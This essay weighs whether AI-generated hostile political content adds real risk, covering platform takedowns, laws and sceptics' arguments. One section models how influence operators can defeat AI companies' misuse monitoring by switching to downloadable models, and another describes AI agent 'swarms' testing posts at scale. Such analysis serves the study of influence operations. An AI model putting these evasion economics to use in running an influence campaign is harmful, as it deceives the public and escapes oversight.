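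YouTube said it terminated the channels for spam, so it did not have to decide whether the videos were false, hostile or AI-written. That made enforcement easier, but it also means other operators can learn less from the case. Chan had claimed in April to be running 106 YouTube accounts. If that was true, most of them either stayed up or had already closed. Clips from the terminated channels were still circulating on TikTok.

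Removal doesn't end the business in Sri Lanka either. In November 2025, ISD reported that at least some of the network's posts broke Facebook's rules on hate speech. The following April, DeSmog found Sri Lankan pages still feeding AI-generated posts to British users, and in May the BBC found more. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) reports that the BBC used Meta's transparency tools to trace one page to Sri Lanka. Facebook already had information showing that the page was not run from Britain, but left it to reporters to act on it.

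Platforms do find some of this content themselves. Published cases overstate the share that outsiders discover, because nobody writes an article when a company quietly deletes a page on its first day. The NATO centre's test avoids this problem because the researchers knew about every account from the start. In that test, the platforms removed half of the accounts without being told. Still, the published cases show that a network can collect tens of millions of views before its platform acts.

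X has been more active in deciding whom to pay, but its rules have little to do with hostility. In July 2026 it said that Grok, its AI model, had become better at detecting people who repeatedly beg for engagement, for example by promising to follow everyone who replies. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that creators who do this three times lose their place in the revenue-sharing programme and may be suspended. X also said it had detected 1.5 million copied posts in a single payment cycle and would pay the original uploader for views of edited copies.

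The library post would pass both checks. It is original, and it doesn't ask anyone to reply, because people will do that anyway.

### Monitoring by AI companies

An AI company can act before a post exists, by watching for customers who use its models to run influence operations and closing their accounts. Musser modelled how much this would cost an operator. Suppose each draft has a probability λ of leading to detection. An operator who wants n usable posts, when only a share p of drafts are usable, must generate n/p drafts, so the expected number of detections is λn/p. If each one costs the operator a penalty P, then

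expected cost of monitoring = P × λn/p

A ban is a small penalty because the operator can open another account. Musser estimated that doing so takes a worker half an hour to two hours and costs $6.84 on average.

An operator who wants 10,000 posts and can use three drafts in four can expect 13 detections if the detection rate is 0.1% per draft. These would cost him $91, or about a cent per post. At 1%, he can expect 133 detections, at 9 cents per post. In the earlier example, using a model and reviewing its drafts saved 31 cents per post compared with paying a writer, so he would still use the model at either rate. He would go back to human writers only if the rate rose above about 3.4%. In Musser's simulations, which allow for uncertainty about wages and speed, this threshold is also between 1% and 10%.

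That calculation assumes that his only alternative is to pay people. If he can download a model and run it privately, he will use the monitored model only as long as

P × λ < cost of reviewing one draft × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

where p₁ is the usable share of drafts from the monitored model and p₂ is the share from the downloadable one. If the downloadable model is 90% as good, then (p₁ − p₂)/p₂ is one ninth. Reviewing a draft costs about 9.8 cents including generation, so the right-hand side is 1.1 cents, and a detection rate of just 0.16% is enough to make him switch. After he switches, better monitoring costs him nothing more. In Musser's simulations, monitoring could cost a campaign of ten million posts up to about $3.5 million if no downloadable model existed, but less than $250,000 if one was 90% as good.

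For short captions, the gap in quality may now be close to zero, in which case monitoring deters very little. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. Monitoring is still useful in a way that Musser's model leaves out. Without monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have published the case reports that supply much of what outsiders know about these operations.

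Stricter monitoring by AI companies would block some legitimate campaigners. A company can't distinguish a volunteer for a local Democratic campaign who asks for twenty angry captions about a library closure from the owner of Millbrook Voices, because it doesn't see the page or its false biography. To detect the owner often enough to matter, it would also have to read a great many political conversations.

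### Where else to intervene

Labels take effect only after a post has reached a reader. They cost platforms little if AI tools mark the content, and a wrong label does less damage than a wrong ban because the post stays up. However, the evidence that labels reduce engagement is mixed, and many creators leave their AI content unlabelled. Labels disadvantage creators who comply and human artists whose work is labelled by mistake. They also don't show that a page's "local parents" live abroad, which might matter more to readers than the use of AI.

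Account checks limit how many posts an operator can publish. Phone verification adds only about ten cents to the price of an account on most big platforms. Requiring identity documents would add far more, but it would also shut out people without papers and endanger people with good reason to hide their names. VKontakte removed more of the fake accounts than any other platform in the NATO centre's test, and fake accounts there cost about 72 euro cents, compared with 1 to 12 cents elsewhere. But Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that its performance may be part of a wider tightening of digital control in Russia. Showing readers which country a page's managers live in is a milder measure, and reporters have already made good use of it.

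Withdrawing payouts targets a commercial operator's motive. It also restricts free expression less than removal does, because people can still read the post. But a partial crackdown is weak when posts are cheap to produce. At a payout of 10 cents per thousand views, a post that costs one cent to make breaks even after 100 views. If the platform withheld payment for a random half of the operator's posts, they would need an average of 200 views each to break even. To raise that to the 4,400 views that a human-written post needs, the platform would have to withhold nearly 98% of payments.

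Excluding the whole account works better, because the operator then loses the income from an audience that took weeks to build. It also makes detection easier, since the platform can examine all of the account's posts and have a person check them before it pays. But a creator who is wrongly excluded can lose their living, and TNW reports that YouTube's spam rules have already caught people who make videos without showing their faces and have never used AI. A fair system would need to give reasons and offer a quick appeal, which costs money.

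Changing payout rules won't deter everyone who posts this content. The pages run from Vietnam and Cambodia earn money from ads on their own websites, so the advertising companies would have to stop paying them. Losing $100 per million views would matter little to a government that pays for propaganda.

Demotion limits how widely a post spreads, and it is the only one of these remedies aimed at hostility itself. It can apply equally to posts by people and machines, so the platform doesn't have to recognise AI text. It also has some experimental support: moving the most hostile posts down the feed made X users about two degrees warmer towards the other party. A platform would need to score each post only once, however many people see it. Losing users' attention could be a bigger drawback than the scoring, although the experiments described earlier found small gains in time spent as well as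 losses.

Accusations of political bias are the hardest objection to answer, because even an accurate and impartial scoring system would give both sides something to complain about. Suppose 6% of one party's posts and 12% of the other's are hostile. A classifier catches 80% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, whichever party they come from. It demotes 6.7% of the first party's posts and 11.4% of the second's, so the second party can complain that it loses almost twice as much reach. But 28% of the first party's demotions are mistakes, compared with 15% of the second's, so the first party can complain that the system is more often wrong when it demotes their posts. The platform could equalise one of these figures by using different thresholds for the two parties, but it would then be openly treating them differently.

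A hostility score also doesn't measure whether the hostility is deserved. A post accusing a government of jailing its critics may score as high as one accusing it of hating children. A classifier that can't distinguish true accusations from false ones will demote both, which will usually help the party in power more than its opponents. Letting users choose a calmer feed avoids most of this objection, but the people who enjoy attacks on the other side are the least likely to choose one.

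### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. Older systems had until December 2, according to iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026). The European Commission has published guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on how to mark output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

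People and businesses that use these systems have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt.

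An operator who made the library post for European readers would probably have to disclose that the picture is AI-generated if it showed a real library, even though the girl is invented. It is less clear whether the caption needs disclosure, because the Act exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility, as Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal* also explains. An operator who skips review to save nine cents would lose that exemption. Few regulators are likely to pursue a one-person business on another continent, so detection depends largely on whether AI companies' marks survive until the post reaches Facebook.

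The AI Act's transparency rules apply whatever the content expresses. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to addressing hostility. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights. They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks. The law lists changes to recommendation systems and advertising as possible steps. It does not set a permitted level of hostility or ban posts that are otherwise legal, so a platform has considerable freedom to decide that its current ranking is acceptable. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the law up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

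The same law protects people from wrongful enforcement. When a platform demotes a post or suspends someone's payments because it considers the content illegal or against its rules, it must normally tell the person why, and larger platforms must also let them appeal. Platforms don't have to give reasons for acting against deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Many of the networks in Sri Lanka and Vietnam post this kind of content, but a platform has to identify them correctly before it can rely on the exception.

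Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, has been able to enforce those duties since March 2025. Platforms must give priority to certain offences, including foreign interference and stirring up racial or religious hatred. The duties apply whether or not AI made the post. But the offence of stirring up religious hatred requires threatening words and an intention to stir up hatred, and foreign interference requires a link to a foreign power. A man in Sri Lanka who posts pictures of soldiers at Dover for advertising money probably commits neither offence. Parliament considered making platforms deal with content that is legal but harmful to adults, but dropped the idea before the Act passed, largely because of free speech objections.

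## Is the added risk large or exaggerated?

People who call the risk exaggerated have been right about elections so far. Studies that looked for AI-made misinformation around the 2024 elections found little of it, and nobody has shown that it decided a national result. Researchers have studied hostility between groups much less. A calculation from the best available experiment suggests that AI could make politically engaged Americans feel colder towards the other party by 0.1 to 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The true figure depends on facts that nobody has measured.

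Two essays contain most of the argument that the added risk is exaggerated. *Misinformation reloaded?* set it out in 2023, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) expanded it after an election cycle in which nearly half of the world's people could vote. Both essays are about false information and elections, so only some of their arguments apply to hostile posts.

### Supply and demand

Sceptics mainly argue that people who want misinformation can already get it. More supply would raise consumption only if some demand were unmet, and *Misinformation reloaded?* finds no sign of that. False posts are free and abundant, many go unnoticed, and a small group of very active users does most of the reading. Conspiracy theories offer a rough test. They are as easy to find online in one country as in another, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that people's circumstances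 matter more than availability.

Hostile posts were plentiful too. In the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, a third of the political posts were highly hostile before the researchers changed anything. A Republican in Millbrook who wanted to read attacks on Democrats could find them before language models existed.

A larger supply of hostile posts can increase how much hostility people see even if nobody is looking for more, because people don't pick each post in their feed. A ranking system selects the posts predicted to get the most engagement from whatever exists. People click on abuse they would rather not have seen, and Twitter's ranking showed users political posts they valued less than those in a chronological feed. Existing posts may also meet the demand for hostility about national politics but not about local disputes, such as one over a town's library. Few people would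 pay a writer to attack the town council for an audience of a few hundred, but it can be worth doing at five cents a post.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) also stress demand in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, but they accept a similar limit. They say their analysis may fit best where races are close and polarised and the main parties are equally good at reaching voters, so people already have all the misinformation they want.

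One of the sceptics' numbers does not apply to hostility. *Misinformation reloaded?* argues that misleading news is so rare that AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. But the feeds in the study by Piccardi and colleagues contained only about two other political posts for every highly hostile one, so the same reasoning gives a factor of about 2 for hostility.

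### Newcomers and what they can afford

People who worry about AI point to the people it has brought into the business of making divisive content, such as the Pakistani creator who posted anti-Muslim videos in a language he barely read. Tech Policy Press' *How to Get Paid to Polarize on TikTok* describes hundreds of accounts in 18 countries that posted AI videos of protests that never happened. Maldita, the Spanish fact-checking organisation that found the accounts, could see no political motive. The owners wanted to gain followers, earn a share of TikTok's revenue or, in some cases, sell the account.

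Profit-seekers were already using political posts to make money on social media in 2020. Stanford researchers working with Meta examined 49 deceptive networks that the company removed around that year's American election. About two-thirds of them sought money and used politics to draw people in, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Is that political post real—or a money-making scam?*. One of the most successful operated from Kosovo and copied its posts from Fox News.

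Kapoor and Narayanan argue that deception was also affordable without AI. They reviewed all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar by hiring a voice actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert, and it never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video that the database listed as AI-made had used a stage actor.

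A few hundred dollars is a small expense for a national campaign but a large one for someone who earns cents per thousand views. At 20 cents per thousand, a $300 fake needs 1.5 million views to break even. The owner of Millbrook Voices made $18 from a post that did well. The review is therefore better evidence about campaigns, which could always afford to deceive, than about people who post for advertising money. Without AI, those people would more realistically have copied other people's posts, as the Kosovo network did.

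The database is also small. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many entries, although a similar list from another organisation had only 133. Neither list would include a caption like the one about the library, because nobody could tell a machine had written it.

### Reaching people

Sceptics give more weight to distribution than to cost. AI makes posts cheaper to produce, but it doesn't give people more time to read them. The Stanford study supports the sceptics with unusually good data, because Meta let the researchers see which users had viewed each network's posts. At least 37 million people on Facebook (15% of active adult users) and 3 million on Instagram (2%) had seen something from the 49 networks. Three of the networks reached more than 70% of the affected users. Networks that posted a lot did not reach many people unless ordinary users reshared their content.

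The other 46 networks may have reached more than the remaining 30%, since one person could see posts from several networks. The study also covers only the networks that Meta caught. Still, it is strong evidence that most people who run such networks fail to find an audience.

In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say that human operators were too slow and expensive to learn what would spread, whereas a sceptic would say that posts have little effect without distribution. Schroeder and colleagues expect "swarms" of AI agents that keep the same identities for months, join communities, win followers and adjust their posts to the reactions they get. A swarm could run millions of small tests and repeat whatever worked.

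One person can already run automated tests, as El and Zou showed, but the gains in their simulations were modest. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expect teams of people and AI to do so before swarms do. The teams that OpenAI caught in 2026 had access to good models but mostly failed to attract readers.

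The low success rate is only partly reassuring, because if 3 in 49 networks succeed and nobody can predict which, making networks cheaper to start should produce more large ones. At the same success rate, ten times as many networks would produce 30 large ones. The rate would probably fall, because the newcomers would compete for the same people. In 2020, those who interacted most with the deceptive posts were older and more conservative than the average user and had been on Facebook longer. But the rate would have to fall by nine-tenths to keep the number of large networks at 3.

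Personalisation is another way AI might help posts reach readers, but Simon and Altay doubt that it will. They cite experiments in which messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than untailored ones, and point out that a campaign still has to pay to show each message to the right person.

Targeting advertisements takes personal data and a budget, but an operator who publishes ordinary posts needs neither, because the ranking system does the targeting for free. He can publish twenty captions about the library and let Facebook show each one to the people most likely to react to it. The experiments also measured persuasion, whereas he is paid for views, whether or not the posts persuade anyone.

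### Fakes that fool nobody

More realistic fakes may not deceive more people. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment in which participants saw a Facebook-style feed of real news about the 2020 Democratic primary. Some of the feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates. The scandal deceived 42% of people as a deepfake video, 44% as audio and 42% as text, and the differences could have been due to chance. The video probably predates today's generators, but the text deceived just as many people without any realistic footage.

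Simon and Altay attribute such results to the importance of the source. A poor-quality smartphone video shared by the BBC will convince more people than a polished one from a stranger, and AI can't give the stranger the BBC's reputation.

Many AI political videos don't try to deceive anyone. News Arena's *AI politics* (2025), an essay first published by The Conversation, argues that they are largely about making memes and money. When Trump posted a video of himself in a crown, dumping faeces on protesters from a fighter jet, he presumably did not expect viewers to think it had happened. The essay bases its claim on examples and other people's reporting, not on a count of videos.

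This is a good answer to fears about misinformation but a poor one to fears about hostility. The fighter jet video deceives nobody but still expresses contempt for the protesters. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which fabricated clips reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor makes the same point about AI advertisements in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Both sources concern feelings towards a single politician, and dislike of a whole party or religion may be harder to change.

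The commercial half of the essay's argument is not very comforting either. One of its examples, the Facebook account USA Journey 897, used to post real police videos and absurd AI clips of people riding tigers and carrying whales. After OpenAI released a new version of its video generator, Sora, on September 30, 2025, the account switched entirely to fake deportation videos and posted several a day. One, showing a Walmart employee being detained, had more than 4 million views. The harmless animal clips had helped build the audience that later saw the fake deportations. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) similarly describes how slop can sustain an exploitative business without being harmful itself.

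Daepp and colleagues also found less deception in Taiwan and India than many had expected, but they disagree with the sceptics about why. They argue that influencers and consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because deception could bring lawsuits and damage their reputations. An anonymous page owner on another continent has little reason to fear lawsuits or a damaged reputation, so their restraint is weak evidence of how he will behave.

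### Pretending to be a crowd

Fake accounts can also mislead people about what a group believes. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "synthetic consensus" for many apparently independent voices making an opinion seem common. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, described a simpler version in CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024), in which AI accounts that merely echo other people's posts can create a "majority illusion".

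The invented Trump supporters on TikTok show how easily someone could produce such a crowd. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that the New York Times found 304 of these accounts on TikTok, and that investigators found about a dozen more across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook and nine on YouTube.

Sceptics reply that repetition has limited power. Simon and Altay cite a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans but reduced it among Democrats. In other experiments, repetition no longer increased belief when people distrusted the source. Carl Miller, a researcher at the think tank Demos, told CJR that influence operations mostly agree with people and flatter them instead of trying to change their minds.

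These replies apply to someone who might adopt the crowd's opinion, but not to someone who hates it. If a Democrat in Millbrook sees a hundred invented Republicans celebrating the closure of the library, she may dislike her Republican neighbours more for a view that few of them hold. She doesn't have to trust the accounts, only to think they are real. This seems the most plausible way AI could increase hostility without persuading anyone of anything, but the evidence for it is thin. Finding 304 accounts does not show that anybody's picture of Republicans changed.

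### What past elections can tell us

Simon and Altay collected estimates of how much election material was AI-made. Most are from 2024.

| Place | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| United States | Election misinformation recorded by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Bangladesh | Items that fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
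| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* reports that AI fakes had become more frequent by the 2025 Philippine midterms, but that simpler manipulations still made up most of what fact-checkers flagged. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections, but not subtler ones.

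That conclusion is fair, but these figures don't measure hostility well. Fact-checkers choose claims that look false, so none of these samples would include the library post, which describes the vote accurately. AI-written text is also much harder to notice than a strange-looking video. And most of the figures count items, but the effect on the public depends on how many times those items are viewed.

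Chang and colleagues come closest to an estimate for hostile posts. They found AI content in about 15% of each side's attacks on Instagram during the 2024 campaign. That figure is far higher than the shares in the table, but it is based on automated labels and doesn't measure how many people saw each post.

Better models may also have made the 2024 figures obsolete. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warn that the absence of a catastrophe that year "should not be mistaken for stability". Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Some were plainly hostile, including one with an invented scene of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate, laughing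 at cards with slogans such as "Celebrate 9/11".

An increase of more than 2,700 times shows that campaigns are no longer reluctant to use AI, but not that voters saw more hostility. Campaigns bought attack advertisements long before they could generate them with AI. When an AI advertisement fills a slot that a campaign would have bought anyway, it clearly displaces another advertisement.

Sceptics can also point to a long list of false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of misinformation, that Meta's release of LLaMA raised the same fear in 2023, and that a 1912 US Senate bill would have criminalised some photo retouching. The people who raised these alarms assumed that cheaper or better fakes would find an audience, and people who warn about AI content today often assume the same. But GPT-2 could barely write a coherent story, so the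 false alarm about it is weak evidence about models that can run a social media account. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence of harm, but they don't justify assuming that none will ever appear.

The size of the added risk is still unclear after the midterms of November 2026. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) summarise research that specialists discussed in Washington a few days before the vote. Much of it concerned election offices and the accuracy of chatbots, which only 8% of American adults had used for information about the election. Those findings don't show how many AI-made attacks people saw in their feeds or how they felt afterwards.

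### A rough calculation

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues lets us put rough limits on the effect. Suppose that for every 100 hostile posts people used to see, they now also encounter 20 made by AI. If none of the 20 replaced a hostile post written by a human, exposure to hostile posts has risen by 20%. If 16 of them did, it has risen by 4%. Both the 20 and the 16 are assumptions, chosen only to show how much the answer can vary.

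The fall in warmth towards the other party is then

cooling = s × a × (1 − d)

where a is the number of AI-made hostile posts as a percentage of earlier hostile exposure, d is the share of them that displaced human posts, and s is the cooling for each 1% increase in exposure.

The experiment gives two values of s. People who saw 23.1% more hostile posts became 2.48 degrees colder, or 0.107 degrees per 1% increase. People who saw 91.2% fewer became 2.11 degrees warmer, or 0.023 degrees per 1% decrease. The table uses both values, with the experiment's 95% confidence intervals scaled the same way.

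| Assumption | Rise in hostile exposure | Cooling, scaled from adding posts | Cooling, scaled from removing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 20% | 2.1 degrees (0.1 to 4.1) | 0.5 degrees (0.03 to 0.9) |
| Four-fifths displaced | 4% | 0.4 degrees (0.03 to 0.8) | 0.1 degrees (0.01 to 0.2) |

Piccardi and colleagues compare their results with the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States, which averages about 0.7 degrees a year. At that rate, the largest central estimate in the table equals about three years of the trend, and the smallest equals less than two months.

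The two values of s differ by a factor of almost five, and there is no clear way to choose between them. Adding posts resembles what AI does, and 20% is close to the 23.1% that the researchers tested, so the third column needs less guesswork. But they added only highly hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, so a post as mild as the one about the library would probably have a smaller effect.

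The experiment lasted a week. Over a longer period, the effect may fade as people get used to an angrier feed, or it may accumulate. It could not keep accumulating at 2.1 degrees a week for long, because the total would exceed the thermometer's full range within a year.

There is some evidence against the idea that the effects of repeated exposure add up to much. Simon and Altay cite a study in which about 1.7 million American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with only very small effects on turnout. That is about three advertisements a day, roughly the number of extra hostile posts that people in Piccardi and colleagues' study would see each day if such posts increased by 20%. However, the advertisements aimed to change voting, and a lifelong Republican can come to despise Democrats without changing her vote.

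### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people knew what share of the hostile posts users see is AI-made. Existing counts mostly cover published or flagged posts. AI Forensics came closer to measuring what people see in June 2025, when it manually checked the top 30 search results for each of 13 hashtags, including #trump and #zelensky, on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. But most people scroll through a feed far more than they search, and manual checks will miss AI-written captions.

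Even a perfect count of AI-made hostile posts would not show how many other hostile posts they displaced. If someone who used to see 100 hostile posts a month now sees 20 AI-made ones in addition, the total is 120 and the AI-made share is 17%. If those 20 posts displace 16 of the original 100, the total is 104 and the share is 19%. The shares are nearly identical, but the person sees 20 more hostile posts in the first case and only 4 more in the second. Using the AI-made share to measure harm therefore requires an assumption about how much displacement occurs, which is the most important question.

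The third unknown is how unevenly the extra posts are distributed. Suppose 100 people each see 100 hostile posts a month and AI adds 2,000 in total, an average rise of 20%. If the extra posts were as concentrated as those of the Russian operation in 2016, one person would see 1,400 of them. The other 99 would see about six each, a rise of 6%, and their feelings toward the other party would cool by 0.7 or 0.1 degrees, instead of 2.1 or 0.5 if the posts were spread evenly. The person who saw 1,400 probably already disliked the other party intensely.

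Real exposure may be less concentrated than that, because hundreds of operators aim at different audiences. Tani found that one network of paid actors, reading scripts that were probably AI-written, drew more than 45 million YouTube views, but view counts don't show whether millions of people watched or a smaller group watched every day.

### Smaller languages and weaker moderation

The sceptics' case is weakest outside rich democracies, as *Misinformation reloaded?* concedes. Its evidence comes mostly from countries with competitive news media, and it does not rule out larger harm elsewhere. Simon and Altay add that AI content could have more influence where few other messages circulate. New attacks may also displace fewer old ones in such places. An English-language feed already has more attacks than it can show, so a new one must push out an old one. In a language with few political pages,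 a new attack may replace a football result instead, which would put the true figure closer to the 20% case than to the 4% case.

The shares in two poorer countries, India and Bangladesh, were as low as those elsewhere, which gives the sceptics some support. But India's figure comes from WhatsApp messages, which spread through forwarding rather than a ranking system, so it may not apply to Facebook or TikTok.

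Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues examine these risks in Africa, mainly in Mali and Ethiopia. Limited internet access restricts how many people an operator can reach directly. An estimated 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries in one survey. But those online include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders whose opinions others hear. A fabricated post can pass from a phone to a radio talk show. Listeners can't notice a strange-looking picture or a suspicious account, and a correction or label on the original post may never reach them.

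The two countries also differ in who would use the tools. In Mali, many domestic and foreign groups compete, and few institutions check what they publish. The Ethiopian state is better able to organise its own online campaigns, and asking a government to police hostile content makes less sense where that government produces some of it.

Models are trained on far less text in many African languages than in English, so an operator may still need local people to write or correct the posts, which reduces the saving. This shortage of text also weakens the software that platforms use to find hostile posts, and Pangram's detector missed more AI-generated text in other languages than in English. In Mali and Ethiopia, political pressure and a lack of reliable sources can also lead fact-checkers to avoid sensitive political claims, which are often the most likely to set groups against each other.
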